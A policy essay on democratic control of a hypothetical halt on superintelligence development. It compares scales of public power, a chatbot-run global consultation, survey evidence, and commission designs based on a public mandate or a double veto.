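Companies and governments sometimes call a process democratic when it only gives them advice. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale from L0 to L5 that measures how much power an authority has actually given up. The last column applies the scale to the commission, with a citizens' assembly chosen by lot as the democratic process.

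| Level | What the democratic process does | What this would mean for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The commission decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority | The assembly gives advice when the commission asks for it |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | The assembly votes to end the halt, but the commission may refuse on published safety grounds |
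| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly's vote is final |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a fixed condition occurs | The assembly must meet every year, whether or not the commission wants it to |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Public bodies can redesign the whole arrangement |

In 2023, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI model, and later used one of the results in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues count this as L1. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts should stay on its platforms, reaches L4 for those rulings but only L1 for its advice on general policy. The board's members don't represent the public, so a process can have a high level of power without being democratic.

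For this reason, Ovadya and colleagues also ask how good the process is, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether people trust the result. Making an assembly's decisions binding would do harm if the assembly were uninformed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation. They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders, those affected can't opt out, and its effects are large enough to justify the cost. Ending a halt on superintelligence meets all three conditions, but the conditions show only who has a claim to be involved, not who is likely to decide well.

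The scale also helps to show how reversible a decision is. At L1, the authority can ignore the public at any time. From L3 upwards, it can do so only if it limited the public process in advance, for example by making the public's decisions binding for only two years. Some critics fear that democratic processes will cause delay, but Ovadya and colleagues reply that they need not be slow if people invest in better ones. That is plausible for a rule about how chatbots treat political arguments, but less reassuring for a decision about a dangerous training run that will finish in a week.

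### A global consultation through chatbots

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore, who wrote *Democratic Reason*, proposes a faster way to involve the public. She would prefer several years of in-person discussion but says there may not be time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, so their owners could start asking people almost immediately what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it.

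The plan has three tiers. First, AI models would interview people around the world and produce a draft constitution for AI within months, recording where regions disagree. Next, people would discuss the draft online, with AI systems as moderators, and correct it. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the text. Each later tier could reverse the one before it, and if time ran out, the world would at least have the latest draft.

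Some evidence suggests that large-scale public consultation is practical. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week. In 2022, Meta organised online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But neither exercise gave the participants any power. A small team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for its models, published in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself.

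Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because chatbot users may not represent humanity. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But those corrections took more than a century, and people may not have that long if developers train a superintelligence on the first draft.

Landemore also warns that AI interviewers aren't neutral. The Economist compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those countries. People might also be unable to trace how a model turned millions of answers into a text. She thinks that several models debating each other would leave a better record, but a few companies would still control all of them.

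The final constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades even though many governments violate it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to chips and joint safety research.

The political scientist Henry Farrell had already criticised similar exercises in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter. A small group that resembles the public can tell a company roughly what the public would think after some discussion. But the public hasn't authorised the group to act for it, can't hold its members to account, and may not hear of their conclusions until they have gone home. The group usually can't bind anyone either. Farrell adds that AI companies tend to ask about awkward subjects, such as how a chatbot should treat disputed opinions, while keeping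 control of new releases and profits. He sees democracy mainly as a way to manage struggles over power, and these exercises don't change who holds it.

His criticism applies strongly to Landemore's first two tiers, which companies would run. It applies less to the third, because she wants governments to give it official standing and commit to acting on the results. Even then, assembly members chosen by lot wouldn't face re-election, as Landa and Pevnick noted about lotteries. The consultation seems most useful for learning what people want from superintelligence. It is a poor way to find out whether a particular model is safe, and Landemore doesn't propose using it for that.

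### When people accept decisions by experts or AI

Surveys find considerable support for experts, but mostly alongside elections. In Pew Research Center's *Globally, Broad Support for Representative and Direct Democracy* (2017), which covered 38 countries, a median of 49% thought it would be good if experts, rather than elected officials, decided what was best for the country. But a median of 78% said representative democracy was good, so many people must have approved of both. They may only have wanted politicians to listen to experts more.

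Support for using AI in political decisions depends on who makes the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment with more than 500 people in Germany. Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic, but they rated the process and the results about as highly when AI made a suggestion and politicians decided. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2021) found that 51% of the Europeans it surveyed favoured giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm, but this may reflect their opinion of members of parliament more than their trust in algorithms.

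Surveys can help a government predict whether people will comply, which matters because resistance can ruin a good decision. But they can't show that an arrangement is justified. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came to light. People also tend to stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, so approval of AI decisions could rise just because AI had become hard to avoid. Stone and Mittelstadt think expertise and accuracy are also poor substitutes for legitimacy, because they concern how well someone uses power, not why that person has it.

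### The commission with a public mandate

Now suppose governments redesign the commission to work like a central bank. Every five years, the member countries' legislatures agree on a mandate. Under it, the halt may end when the yearly chance of catastrophe without the halt would be below one in 10,000, and the commission may not restrict ordinary teaching and publishing. The commission estimates the danger, sets the computing thresholds and announces when the condition is met. The legislatures can change the mandate or dismiss the commissioners.

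If the commission thinks ending the halt is too dangerous but the public wants to end it, the legislatures can raise the risk limit to one in 1,000, but they can't order the commission to report a lower estimate. Voters can then see that politicians chose to accept more risk, and hold them responsible. If the commission thinks ending the halt is safe and the public doesn't, the halt will end unless the legislatures tighten the mandate. Creating a superintelligence may be irreversible, so the treaty should delay the decision for perhaps six months to give the legislatures time to act.

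This design works badly if the experts disagree. Suppose half of the members put the risk at one in 1,000 and half at one in a million. The ordinary average is about one in 2,000, so the halt continues. The geometric mean, which statisticians often use for numbers that differ by large factors, is about one in 32,000, so the halt ends. The public has set the limit, but the choice of average determines the result. The mandate would also have to specify which average to use, and few legislators would realise how much depended on it.

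This design makes it easier to stop a project quickly than to permit one. If a company is days from completing a forbidden training run, the commission can order it to stop under its existing mandate. But suppose a country outside the treaty is weeks from building superintelligence, and some members want to build their own first. The mandate doesn't cover this, and the legislatures may take months to agree on a new one. An emergency power like the British Treasury's would let governments issue an order at once, which would lapse after 28 days unless the legislatures approved it. But 28 days might be enough to build a superintelligence, and the order's lapse wouldn't undo that.

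### The commission with a double veto

The other design follows the October 2025 statement. The halt ends only if both the commission certifies that ending it is safe and a global citizens' assembly, which meets every year, votes to end it. Neither body can overrule the other.

Any disagreement therefore keeps the halt in place. This protects people from overly bold experts and from an impatient public. It also comes closer to meeting Estlund's acceptability requirement, because nobody has to accept a new danger on the experts' word alone. But the design ignores the harm a halt can do. A patient who needs a treatment that only advanced AI could find gains little from the two vetoes over risk and has no way to block the delay. Either body could also withhold its agreement to gain something unrelated to safety, such as a larger share of the benefits for its members' countries.

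| Situation | Public mandate with expert thresholds | Double veto |
|---|---|---|
| Experts think ending the halt is safe, but the public disagrees | It ends after six months unless the legislatures tighten the mandate | It continues |
| Experts think ending it is unsafe, but the public wants to end it | It continues unless the legislatures openly accept more risk | It continues |
| A company is days from completing a forbidden run | The commission orders it to stop | The same, provided the vetoes apply only to ending the halt |
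| A country outside the treaty is weeks from superintelligence | Governments can act under an emergency power, if the treaty includes one | Nobody can end the halt in time unless both bodies can meet and agree at once |
| The commission fails to respond | The legislatures can replace its members | The halt continues by default |

For a rough estimate of how much protection the second veto adds, suppose again that the commission is wrong 10% of the time and the public 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If ending the halt is unsafe, the commission alone would end it 10% of the time, but requiring both to agree reduces that to 2%. Requiring both also lowers the chance of ending the halt when it is safe to do so, from 90% to 72%.

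If the danger lasted for ten years, with a review each year and independent errors, the commission alone would have a 65% chance of ending the halt too early at some point, compared with 18% under the double veto. These figures are too high, because members who were right last year will probably be right again this year. Even so, each review is another chance to make a mistake that can't be undone, whereas a needless delay can end at the next review.

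The second veto adds no protection if the assembly believes whatever the commission tells it, and the chance that a single review ends the halt when it is unsafe to do so goes back up to 10%. An assembly of ordinary people would have to learn about AI from somebody, and the commission's members would be the obvious choice. So the assembly would need its own budget and advisers, including experts who disagree with the commission, and enough time to hear them argue.
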